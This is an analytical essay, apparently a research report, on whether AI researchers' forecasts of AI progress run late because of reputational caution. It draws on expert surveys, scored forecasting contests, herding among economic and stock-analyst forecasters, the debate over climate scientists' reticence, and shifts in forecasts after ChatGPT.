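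Researchers' forecasts were too late for some tasks and too early for others. They were a few months late for poker, about three years late for essays, about five years late for Atari, and roughly 25 years late for the Putnam. They were too early for laundry and for Angry Birds, where a player has to predict how towers of blocks will fall. Someone planning a robot business would therefore have been misled by assuming that expert forecasts are cautious.

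The size of the error in the Atari forecast depends on how the researchers' individual forecasts are combined. The date in the table comes from averaging everyone's curves. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median of the curves' parameters and got late 2033, which was more than 13 years too late. *Atari early*, a blog post about the result, used 2026. For HLMI, the choice of method moves the 2016 forecast by only about three years.

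The pattern looks more like a misunderstanding of which tasks are hard than like fear. It fits Melanie Mitchell's point that some human skills are surprisingly easy for machines and others surprisingly difficult. Researchers in 2016 knew that computers could not yet read a paragraph reliably, so it was natural to think university mathematics was much further off. They had less reason to foresee that large language models would improve at both.

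Researchers corrected some of these dates before the results came in. In 2019, a new sample expected 13 of 18 repeated milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. According to Zhang and colleagues' figures, the forecast for the Putnam moved 29 years closer, and the forecast for a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. These forecasts moved closer even though the 2019 question was stricter, requiring a laboratory to have publicly achieved the milestone. The forecast date for HLMI did not change.

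That combination could reflect a narrower kind of caution. A norm against talking about human-level machines need not affect opinions about poker, so researchers may have felt free to be bold about particular programs while still feeling that HLMI belonged safely after 2050. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's milestone forecasts and their HLMI forecasts, which suggests that many respondents did not base their HLMI forecasts on their milestone forecasts. The same finding also fits the technical view that success at narrow tasks is weak evidence of general intelligence.

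Between 2022 and 2023, by contrast, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 repeated milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of those moved later. Most of the milestones were already expected within a decade, so their dates had little room to move earlier, but the difference is another sign that researchers did not derive their HLMI dates from forecasts for separate tasks.

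### Seniority and region

If living through a winter makes people cautious, older researchers should give later dates. Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority, measured from the start of the doctorate, nor citations predicted HLMI forecasts in 2016. In their regression, one standard deviation more seniority went with a predicted wait about 10% longer. The margin of error runs from roughly 15% shorter to 42% longer, so a moderate effect can't be ruled out. The much larger 2023 sample also showed no significant effect of time in the field or of citations.

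This counts against the idea that late forecasts come from personal memories of an AI winter, but the test is weak because few respondents could have had such memories. The median career in the 2016 sample was six years. On average, respondents had started their doctorates 8.6 years before the survey, and people who ignored the invitation had started theirs 11.1 years before it. Someone who looked for a first job in 1990 would have been in the field for about 25 years by 2016. Even the most senior quarter of the sample probably contained few such people.

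Researchers who joined the field during the deep learning boom had never lost a grant to an AI winter, yet they forecast dates as late as everyone else's. If the winters explain those dates, these researchers must have learned caution from teachers, textbooks and stories. A norm passed on this way would affect all ages equally, so comparing age groups could not reveal it.

Region made a much bigger difference. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. The medians for the two countries with the most respondents were 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. After controlling for seniority, citations, gender and question format, the regression implies that North Americans expected to wait almost three times as long as Asians, and Europeans about 1.7 times as long as Asians.

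That order roughly matches the history. Most of the famous failed promises were American, the best-known funding cuts were American and British, and the stories circulated mainly in English. Researchers who had studied in China may have absorbed less of this history. Grace and colleagues also note that many of the Asian respondents now studied or worked outside Asia. They would then have faced the same reviewers and conference audiences as their North American colleagues, so a difference that persisted after they moved is more likely to reflect beliefs formed early on than forecasts adjusted to suit a current audience.

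But region also stands for other things, including general attitudes to technology and habits in answering surveys. Nor do the regional differences fit a simple explanation based on caution. For truck driving, the North American and Asian medians were almost identical, at 10.6 and 10.2 years. For the automation of AI research, Europeans gave the shortest forecast, 80 years, compared with 109 for Asians and 124 for North Americans. The regional gap was proportionally widest for HLMI, the most abstract question and the one on which respondents had the least evidence.

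Later surveys found a gap in the same direction. In 2019 people who had studied in Asia again gave significantly earlier dates than North Americans, although Zhang and colleagues caution that none of their significant results would survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made. In 2023 Grace and colleagues found that the Asian date was 11 years earlier than that of all other regions combined. Because they did not compare Asia with North America alone, the smaller gap does not prove that the regions were converging. It is also about as large as the change in the whole field's forecast between 2022 and 2023.

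## Scored forecasts by AI experts and outsiders

Forecasting contests, unlike the surveys of AI researchers, pay or rank people by accuracy, so a contestant who gives a later date than she believes can expect to do worse. Contests also attract outsiders, who have no grants or standing in AI to protect. If outsiders predict advances as late as AI experts do, the field's penalty for hype can't fully explain why forecasts are late.

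The best-known outsiders are superforecasters, named for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually about geopolitics. Most contests on AI use benchmarks, standard sets of problems for comparing AI systems. A high benchmark score is a long way from human-level AI, but forecasters can find out within a few years whether their benchmark forecasts were too cautious.

### Steinhardt's contests

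In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released the MATH benchmark, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over four years. Professional forecasters typically earn money under a proper scoring rule, which pays them most on average if they report the probabilities they really believe. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared their first predictions with the results:

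| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The results for MATH and MMLU were far in the tails of the contestants' probability distributions. The contestants had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025.

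The record on MATH was about 7% until the day of the deadline, when a language model called Minerva raised it to 50.3%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The timing was bad luck, but it only partly excuses the contestants, because they had treated a jump of this size as almost impossible and were also wrong about MMLU.

Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty a contestant could express on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range without this limit. He thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his range anyway. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Their software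 had no such limit, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even by that year.

All these people had money to gain from accuracy, and they still expected far too little of AI in mathematics. Steinhardt inferred that the median machine learning researcher would have missed by more than the contestants, though he had no recorded forecasts to check. He had been surprised at how high the contestants' forecasts for MATH were, and he considered himself bolder than the typical researcher. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do.

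A year later, Steinhardt changed his mind. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviews forecasts for June 2023, including his own. The MATH record had risen to 69.6%, near the middle of his forecast distribution, and he had only slightly underestimated MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, did about as well. The MATH result was within the range that Hypermind's contestants forecast, but they again missed MMLU badly. He ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts in a larger tournament held in 2022, then that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last.

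Steinhardt thinks he had underrated experts because he was judging them by "informal hallway conversations". People take more care over a formal forecast with money attached, and the experts who volunteer one are probably better than average. If researchers are more cautious in conversation than in scored forecasts, some of them may be softening their views in front of colleagues. But nobody compared the same researchers in both settings, and after Minerva everyone could see how suddenly MATH scores might rise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises the contests as showing that researchers improved in the second year. This goes beyond the evidence, because for the first year there were only Steinhardt's impressions of them.

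### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The larger tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to answer questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants completed four stages of forecasting and discussion, and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

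By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025. A companion article, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

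| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters were further off than the experts on all four forecasts. The experts assigned about two and a half times as much probability to the actual outcomes. Both groups thought an Olympiad gold by mid-2025 was unlikely, so the median date in each group must have been later.

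Progress in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so anyone who underestimated that progress would miss them together, and they should not count as four separate failures. An event given a 25% probability is also not a great surprise when it happens. On this evidence, the experts look moderately too cautious and the superforecasters considerably too cautious.

If the field penalized bold forecasts, AI experts should have predicted later dates than outsiders did, but they predicted earlier ones. This is evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't rule it out. The tournament rewarded accuracy, which gave AI experts a reason to set aside concerns about their reputations, and they may still be more cautious when speaking to a journalist or a grant panel. Experts who agree to spend months on existential risk probably also take rapid AI progress more seriously than their colleagues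 do.

Few AI experts took part. According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, only nine gave a date for "advanced AI", a system that could pass a demanding conversation test and three other tests. Their median was 2046, against 2060 for the superforecasters. On a question about explosive economic growth by 2100, five domain experts gave a median of 25% in the tournament, but 23 domain experts gave a median of 5% in an unpaid survey afterwards. A few unusual people could evidently change the expert figures a lot. The superforecasters gave about 3% both times, so the tournament's incentives don't seem to have raised or lowered their answers.

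The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their bolder forecasts may reflect enthusiasm for their own subject more than superior knowledge, but either way AI experts do not stand out as a group that had learned to be cautious.

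Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters were still skilled in general but had trouble with AI in particular.

### The expert panel and the forecasts for 2025

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked for predictions on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure almost immediately.

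The error is smaller than it sounds because, as a reader of the article pointed out, the set contained only 15 hard problems. The leading models had each solved one of them when the panel answered, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. Even so, they had allowed four more years for a gain that took weeks. A quarter of the superforecasters were less cautious and expected at least 60% by 2030. Experts and superforecasters give similar answers to most of the panel's questions, and where they differ, the experts usually expect more progress.

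The order reversed on a question about forecasting itself, with superforecasters expecting faster progress than AI experts did. ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI forecasters with that of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the panel's median dates for AI to pull ahead as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. By July 2026 several models were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The question remains open because AI has yet to pull ahead, but 2028 currently looks like the best forecast. The group that knows forecasting best gave that date, which suggests that familiarity with a task matters more to these forecasts than working in AI.

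A survey for 2025 drew on a much bolder crowd. AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, as *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results a year later:

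| Measure | Value in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
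| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was very close for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, seven points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low for Cybench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, but later corrected that result to 72.6%, which makes the error almost 13 points. Across the five benchmarks, 70% to 87% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome, so most respondents judged their uncertainty reasonably well.

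While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was roughly 30% too low before the announcement and roughly 10% too high after it, which suggests that people revised their forecasts within weeks when the evidence was strong.

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts in writing, and Epoch AI found two main reasons for the low numbers. Some respondents just thought the benchmark was hard and didn't extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model was good at hacking would bring scrutiny. This second group expected companies to hold back for fear of looking dangerous, not for fear of looking foolish.

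The revenue forecast was wrong by almost half. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, the growth rates respondents mentioned would have produced a forecast of at most $19.2 billion. These respondents were hardly afraid of hype, but their forecasts could still be late when growth was faster than anything in the recent past, so a late forecast does not show that the forecaster was cautious. Bold long-run views did not help with short-run forecasts either, since respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored no better on the benchmarks than the others.

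### Whether outsiders borrowed the field's caution

A defender of the explanation can reply that superforecasters were late because they picked up the field's caution second-hand. They might have deferred to AI experts, or read about past failed promises and treated AI predictions as generally unreliable.

The results suggest that superforecasters did not simply defer to the experts in the tournament. If they had, they would have given earlier dates and higher benchmark scores. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes one superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, who had the impression that he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts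 he dealt with.

It is harder to rule out that the superforecasters deferred to experts outside the tournament. Their median of 2060 for advanced AI is almost the same as the dates AI researchers gave for HLMI in the 2016 and 2019 surveys. The match may be a coincidence, because HLMI is a much harder target. But one team's written summary cited a survey date of 2059 as a sign that researchers' forecasts were moving closer.

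These summaries, which Hadshar quotes at length, are the best evidence of what the forecasters were thinking. When teams cited authorities, it was often to support *earlier* dates. One recommended some deference to the Metaculus crowd, to Ray Kurzweil and to Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on AI timelines. Another wrote that most experts expected AGI within one to three decades and that AI was often ahead of expert predictions. Teams also cited experts who thought deep learning could not lead to AGI without a fundamental breakthrough.

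Teams repeatedly cited the history of failed predictions as a reason for later dates. One wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts "have erred on the side of extreme optimism" and advised treating their forecasts skeptically. Another noted that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and had attracted many optimistic predictions. A third linked to Wikipedia's list of past AI predictions and to Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 as support. So people who had never worked in AI knew about the field's failed predictions, and some used them to discount the experts they were arguing with.

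Part of the explanation could therefore still hold in a changed form, with the outsiders' late dates reflecting sincere caution learned from the field's history. But it is uncertain how much that history affected their forecasts. The summaries list it alongside technical doubts about training data, the cost of computing power and the difficulty of combining many skills in one system, and nobody measured how much each argument mattered. The quoted passages also concern AGI and catastrophe, whereas the clearest errors were in forecasts of test scores two years ahead, and Kurzweil's record is a poor guide to how fast a model will improve at school mathematics.

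On the benchmarks, at least one participant drew the opposite lesson from history, citing the results of Steinhardt's first contest: "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress." Superforecasters at first gave a 95% chance that the MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, apparently because many had not heard about Minerva. They raised their forecasts considerably after learning about it, but the forecasts were still too low.

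The superforecasters' caution may also have come from their experience forecasting other subjects. Over the tournament's 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or another that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who has built a good record on such questions has learned that dramatic change usually doesn't happen. That lesson is useful for forecasting nuclear weapons or international treaties, but it could make her slow to recognize rapid progress in AI, even if she had never heard of an AI winter.

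## Reputation and caution among economic forecasters and climate scientists

Few AI researchers publish forecasts regularly, so it is hard to trace how a wrong forecast affected their careers. Economists and stock analysts publish forecasts year after year and soon learn the outcome, so researchers can measure how reputation affects these forecasters. There is no comparable data for climate scientists, but they have argued in detail about whether fear of sounding alarmist made their projections too mild.

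### Economists who sign their forecasts

Every December, *Business Week* published named economists' forecasts for the coming year. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, used them to test whether forecasters care only about accuracy. If they do, experience should not affect how far they stray from the consensus, the average of all the forecasts. The sample ran from 1971 to 1992 and included 118 economists and 15 statistical models, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996).

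Lamont found that forecasters' predictions of economic growth moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus for every ten years of experience they gained. That is a moderate effect, since the standard deviation of the forecasts for a single year averaged about 0.84 points. The more experienced forecasters were also less accurate, so better knowledge probably doesn't explain why they departed from the consensus.

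Most of the change came from 11 people who founded consulting firms named after themselves. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little. Lamont thought that owners wanted publicity and that an unusual forecast brought it. He concluded that a bad prediction hurts a forecaster less than a good one helps. Explaining late AI forecasts by fear of hype assumes the opposite, at least for bold predictions. The founders of AI companies may have been more like these consultants than like academics applying for grants.

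Marinovic and colleagues fitted their model of reputation and forecasting contests to the same survey, extended to 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their private evidence a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that honest forecasters would give it. Economists who were overconfident about their own information would produce the same pattern even if they didn't care about publicity.

Economists can exaggerate their individual disagreements while the profession as a whole is too cautious. In those data, the average forecast was 2.7% growth and the average outcome was 3.2%, although with only 33 years of outcomes the gap could be due to chance.

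### The same test without names

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took over in 1990, identifies its participants only by code number. Croushore (1993), in *Introducing*, explains that anonymity lets an economist report what she believes even if it contradicts her firm's official position. She also has less reason to stay near the consensus, but nobody can hold her accountable for a careless answer.

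Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated Lamont's test on this survey and got a contradictory result. Komaki and Yajima (2009), in *マクロ経済予測の予測形成におけるPublicity効果*, later ran similar tests on named and anonymous surveys in the United States and Europe. They also summarise the two earlier studies:

| Study | Survey | Names published? | Change in distance from the consensus with experience |
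|---|---|---|---|
| Lamont | *Business Week*, 1971–92 | Yes | Up by 0.14 to 0.35 points per decade, depending on the estimate |
| Stark | Survey of Professional Forecasters, same years | No | Negative, not statistically significant |
| Komaki and Yajima | Consensus Economics, US and Europe, 1999–2008 | Yes | Negative, not statistically significant |
| Komaki and Yajima | US Survey of Professional Forecasters, 1999–2008 | No | Close to zero, not statistically significant |
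| Komaki and Yajima | European Central Bank survey, 1999–2008 | No | Negative, not statistically significant |

Economists seem to stop seeking attention when nobody can see their names, but the first two rows may also differ because the surveys included different kinds of people. Lamont's effect came largely from 11 founders, and Stark could not use the personal details needed to identify similar people in the anonymous survey. In one round that Croushore describes, only five of the 36 participants came from economic consulting firms. If the anonymous survey included few founders, the effect would have disappeared even with names attached.

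Komaki and Yajima found no effect of experience in the later named surveys either, which also counts against anonymity as the explanation. They suggest that most of those forecasts appeared under an institution's name, so an individual economist had less to gain from standing out. They did find that forecasters tended to keep their position relative to the others from one year to the next, as if those who had been more pessimistic than their rivals wanted to remain so. This tendency was weaker in the anonymous surveys, and a trial calculation also showed less herding in them.

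Hiding names also makes no difference if economists reuse their published numbers, which they may have distorted for the public. Gemmi and Valchev found that professional forecasters overreact to their own information and underreact to information everyone shares, as they would if they wanted to stand out. They did not find this bias in forecasts made without such incentives. Their *Biased surveys* estimates that economists' actual beliefs are 30% to 100% less spread out than the forecasts they submit to the Philadelphia survey.

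Stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings for brokerage firms, provide a cleaner test. Thomson Reuters, which distributes their research, began publishing some of it anonymously. In *Anonymous Forecasts*, Lin found that analysts who became anonymous grew less optimistic and more accurate relative to those who did not. The change was larger for analysts whose identity was hard to discover elsewhere, which suggests that anonymity caused it. Few respondents to the AI surveys had already published a date they could reuse, so their late answers are better evidence of what they believed than the economists' anonymous forecasts are.

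### Young analysts and their jobs

In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced security analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after allowing for accuracy.

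The second result matters more for explaining late AI forecasts, because a penalty for boldness itself gives analysts a reason to move their forecasts towards the consensus even when they think it is wrong.

Hong and colleagues found that inexperienced analysts behaved as one would expect given these incentives. They stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to publish early and revised their forecasts more often. Waiting for colleagues to publish first keeps an analyst silent for a while. In a field where people rarely publish forecasts, a junior researcher who waits for others could stay silent for years.

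Caution of this sort may waste information. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage. Bold forecasts were more accurate than herding forecasts, unlike the radical forecasts of Lamont's economists. This may be because analysts' unusual forecasts can reflect good information about a company, while economists who run consultancies may make unusual forecasts only to attract attention.

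Marinovic and colleagues cite two studies in which analysts gave too much weight to their own information, so it would still be wrong to conclude that analysts generally herd. This is compatible with the evidence on careers, because young analysts can exaggerate less than older ones even if analysts as a whole exaggerate.

A penalty for boldness does not determine whether forecasts will be too high or too low. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that, among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to move to better jobs. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, for analysts covering shares their own firm had helped to sell, and during the stock market mania of the time. An AI company raising money may similarly favour employees who expect rapid progress, especially in a boom.

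*Analyst Forecast Consistency* describes analysts who deliberately forecast too low. If an analyst's forecasts are always ten cents below actual earnings, investors can add ten cents, but they can't correct for errors that keep changing. Analysts with consistent errors were less likely to lose status, and analysts gained more from forecasting low when large institutions owned more of the company's shares. This is the closest example in finance to a forecaster who gains by sounding cautious. The gain depends on clients seeing many forecasts from the same analyst and learning her habits, which is impossible when a researcher makes one prediction about the 2060s.

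### Hansen's charge of reticence

James Hansen, a climate modeller at NASA, thought scientists were understating how far the sea might rise. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007), he argued that waiting for firmer evidence was dangerous because ice sheets and the climate respond slowly, so by the time a large rise became obvious, people might no longer be able to prevent it. He wanted a panel of leading scientists to hear the evidence and promptly publish a report in plain language.

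Hansen suggested that this reticence might come from the scientific method itself, which rewards scepticism. Scientists who have learned to doubt every claim may sincerely hold back from an alarming conclusion, which would be internalised caution. But he also thought that scientists were under pressure to be conservative, which could lead them to shade their conclusions or stay silent.

Some of Hansen's evidence of pressure came from his own career. In *Business As Usual Will Cause Catastrophic Sea Level Rise* (2007), he wrote that after he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised parts of the paper. He also thought that speaking out had not benefited the glaciologist John Mercer, who had warned that the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate.

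Hansen's account is more concrete than the testimony from AI, since neither Legg nor Altman described losing a grant in this way. But it is still his version of a government decision. The energy department may have objected to the paper's implications for fossil fuels, rather than to how bold its forecasts were by scientific standards.

In *Dangerous Reticence* (2016), Hansen recalls a later dispute about wording. He submitted a paper to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with two very favourable reviews, but an anonymous member of the editorial board insisted that he remove "normative" statements, including the word "dangerous". He withdrew the paper and published it in another journal. The objection was to a value judgement, and meeting it need not have changed any number in the paper. But readers who never look at the numbers may judge the risk by such words.

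BioEd Online reported that other scientists were dismayed by what they saw as Hansen's impatience with science's inherent caution. Some of them had a specific objection. Hansen had proposed that the sea might rise five metres this century, which he considered a far better estimate than one that assumed a steady response. (If ice sheets added one centimetre in the first decade and the amount doubled every decade, the total would reach about five metres after nine decades.)

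Glaciologists replied on the climate science blog RealClimate (2008) that it was reasonable to consider very high rates of sea level rise, given how much was unknown about moving ice, but a mistake to present an untested hypothesis as a supported theory. If Hansen called their refusal to project such a rise reticence, they could answer that they had discussed the possibility openly and had no sound way to put a number on it. Researchers who decline to give a date for human-level AI can make the same defence.

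### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists, whom sceptics had accused of alarmism for two decades, had more often been too cautious than too alarmist. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to scientific norms such as restraint, objectivity, dispassion and moderation. A scientist who thinks a dispassionate conclusion is more scientific may demand stronger evidence for an alarming result than for a reassuring one.

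dana1981 (2013) notes in *Climate Scientists Erring on the Side of Least Drama* that Brysse and colleagues relied on other people's comparisons of past projections with outcomes. These comparisons showed that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had underpredicted at least some important features of global warming, and that overprediction was less common. Brysse and colleagues also looked more closely at the depletion of ozone over the Arctic and the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

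The record on sea level both supports and weakens their case. A 2007 comparison by Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues, relayed in the mailing-list post *Scientific Reticence*, found that projections starting in 1990 were correct for carbon dioxide and global temperature but 50% too low for sea level. A general reluctance to alarm people should have lowered the temperature projection too, since warming is also alarming. The error seems to have come from something particular to sea level. Similarly, AI researchers in 2016 badly misjudged university mathematics but were nearly right about poker.

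A 2019 post on RealClimate offers an explanation of that kind. Its author was not convinced by Hansen or by Brysse and colleagues, and thought their examples showed a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. Scientists who cannot calculate how quickly an ice sheet will break up may leave the break-up out of their projection, which makes the total too low even if none of them was afraid of sounding dramatic. The author thought scientists should learn to state more clearly what a projection leaves out, and warned that the idea of least drama gives people an excuse to dismiss any scientist who doubts an exciting doomsday scenario.

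This is a strong objection, because Brysse and colleagues inferred a motive from errors that also have a technical explanation. But it does not rule out the influence of scientific norms. Scientists had to decide how to handle a process they could not calculate, and they could have given a wider range or a prominent warning instead of leaving it out. Their training may have made omission seem more respectable.

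A preference for what can be calculated would probably have led AI forecasters to predict earlier dates for human-level AI, since the few people in the 1970s and 1980s who are known to have predicted a date did so by extending trends in computing power.

In 2019 Oreskes and Oppenheimer, who had both worked on the 2013 paper, made the same case in an essay with the philosopher Dale Jamieson. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Learned Conservatism of Climate Scientists* (2019) agreed that scientists had been too conservative in their statements. This agreement shows that the idea had spread, but testing it fairly would require a complete list of old projections, chosen before anyone knew which had been too low.

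### What carries over to AI

The best evidence that professional forecasters shade their forecasts comes from analysts. They forecast differently when they were anonymous, and some of the youngest lost their jobs for making bold forecasts. But employers and clients could soon compare those forecasts with a company's results. Forecasts of human-level AI can't be checked so soon. This might make conformity worse, since studies cited by Marinovic and colleagues found that analysts herded more when they forecast further ahead or in more uncertain conditions.

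If junior AI researchers behaved like junior analysts, they would give dates close to the field's usual date, but not necessarily later ones. The AI surveys found no clear relation between seniority and the expected date of HLMI, but that comparison could miss herding. A better check would be whether junior researchers' signed forecasts cluster more tightly than those of senior researchers.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that concern for reputation keeps experts silent. The economists and analysts in these studies had all chosen to publish, so the studies provide little information about people who kept quiet, apart from the young analysts who waited. Hansen's complaint is more directly about silence, but it rests on his impression of his colleagues and on a few episodes.

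The climate dispute bears mainly on internalised caution. Outsiders accused climate scientists of alarmism, whereas AI researchers had to live down their own field's failed promises. The closest case in Brysse and colleagues is a 1992 prediction of Arctic ozone depletion that did not come true, a small failure compared with the promises of Simon and Minsky. If the least-drama hypothesis is right, scientists can become too cautious without anything like an AI winter, simply by trying to sound like good scientists. AI researchers learned many of the same norms, so scientific culture could have produced their late forecasts even if memories of the winters had little influence.

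## Forecasts before and after the release of ChatGPT

Economists have compared named forecasts with anonymous ones, but the main surveys of AI researchers never did. The closest substitute is a natural experiment, an unplanned change that resembles a deliberate test, which began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the following year, it became much more respectable to say that human-level AI might be near, and companies could raise money by saying so. If researchers had been giving later dates for fear of looking foolish, their forecasts should have shifted to earlier dates once that fear eased.

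Expert forecasts moved earlier after the release of ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was also strong evidence about what AI could do. A researcher who gave an earlier date in 2023 may have stopped worrying about hype, or may have been surprised by ChatGPT's answers.

Confidential surveys help a little in separating changes in belief from changes in what researchers were willing to say, because a weaker penalty for early forecasts should barely affect answers that nobody can trace. The survey date for HLMI still moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after changing by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so most of the shift was probably a change in belief. Internalised caution could still have played a part, because a researcher who sincerely thought that only cranks predicted early dates may have taken ChatGPT more seriously after seeing respected colleagues do so.

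Forecasts have also swung in both directions since then. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, says that early dates for AGI became popular in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In the second half of the year, the predicted dates moved even later than they had been before. Companies had much the same reasons to predict AGI soon in both halves of the year, so people seem to have been reacting to news about the technology, or to one another's moods, more than to any change in what they could safely say.

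### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both dismissed Shane Legg's date of 2028 for human-level AI. In 2023, TIME reported that they had "abruptly changed their minds" and now expected it in five to 20 years.

In May 2023, Hinton told the New York Times he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. In other interviews, he gave technical reasons for changing his mind. GPT-4 seemed to contain far more knowledge than any person despite having far fewer connections than a human brain, so he suspected that it had a better way of learning. He also pointed out that copies of a digital model can share whatever one of them learns, which people cannot do. In July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that systems such as ChatGPT had surprised him. He had previously thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it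 could be a few years or decades away.

In these statements, both men described changing a sincere belief, and neither said he had been hiding his real view. Hinton did say he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, but he did not say he had held back a forecast because of his colleagues.

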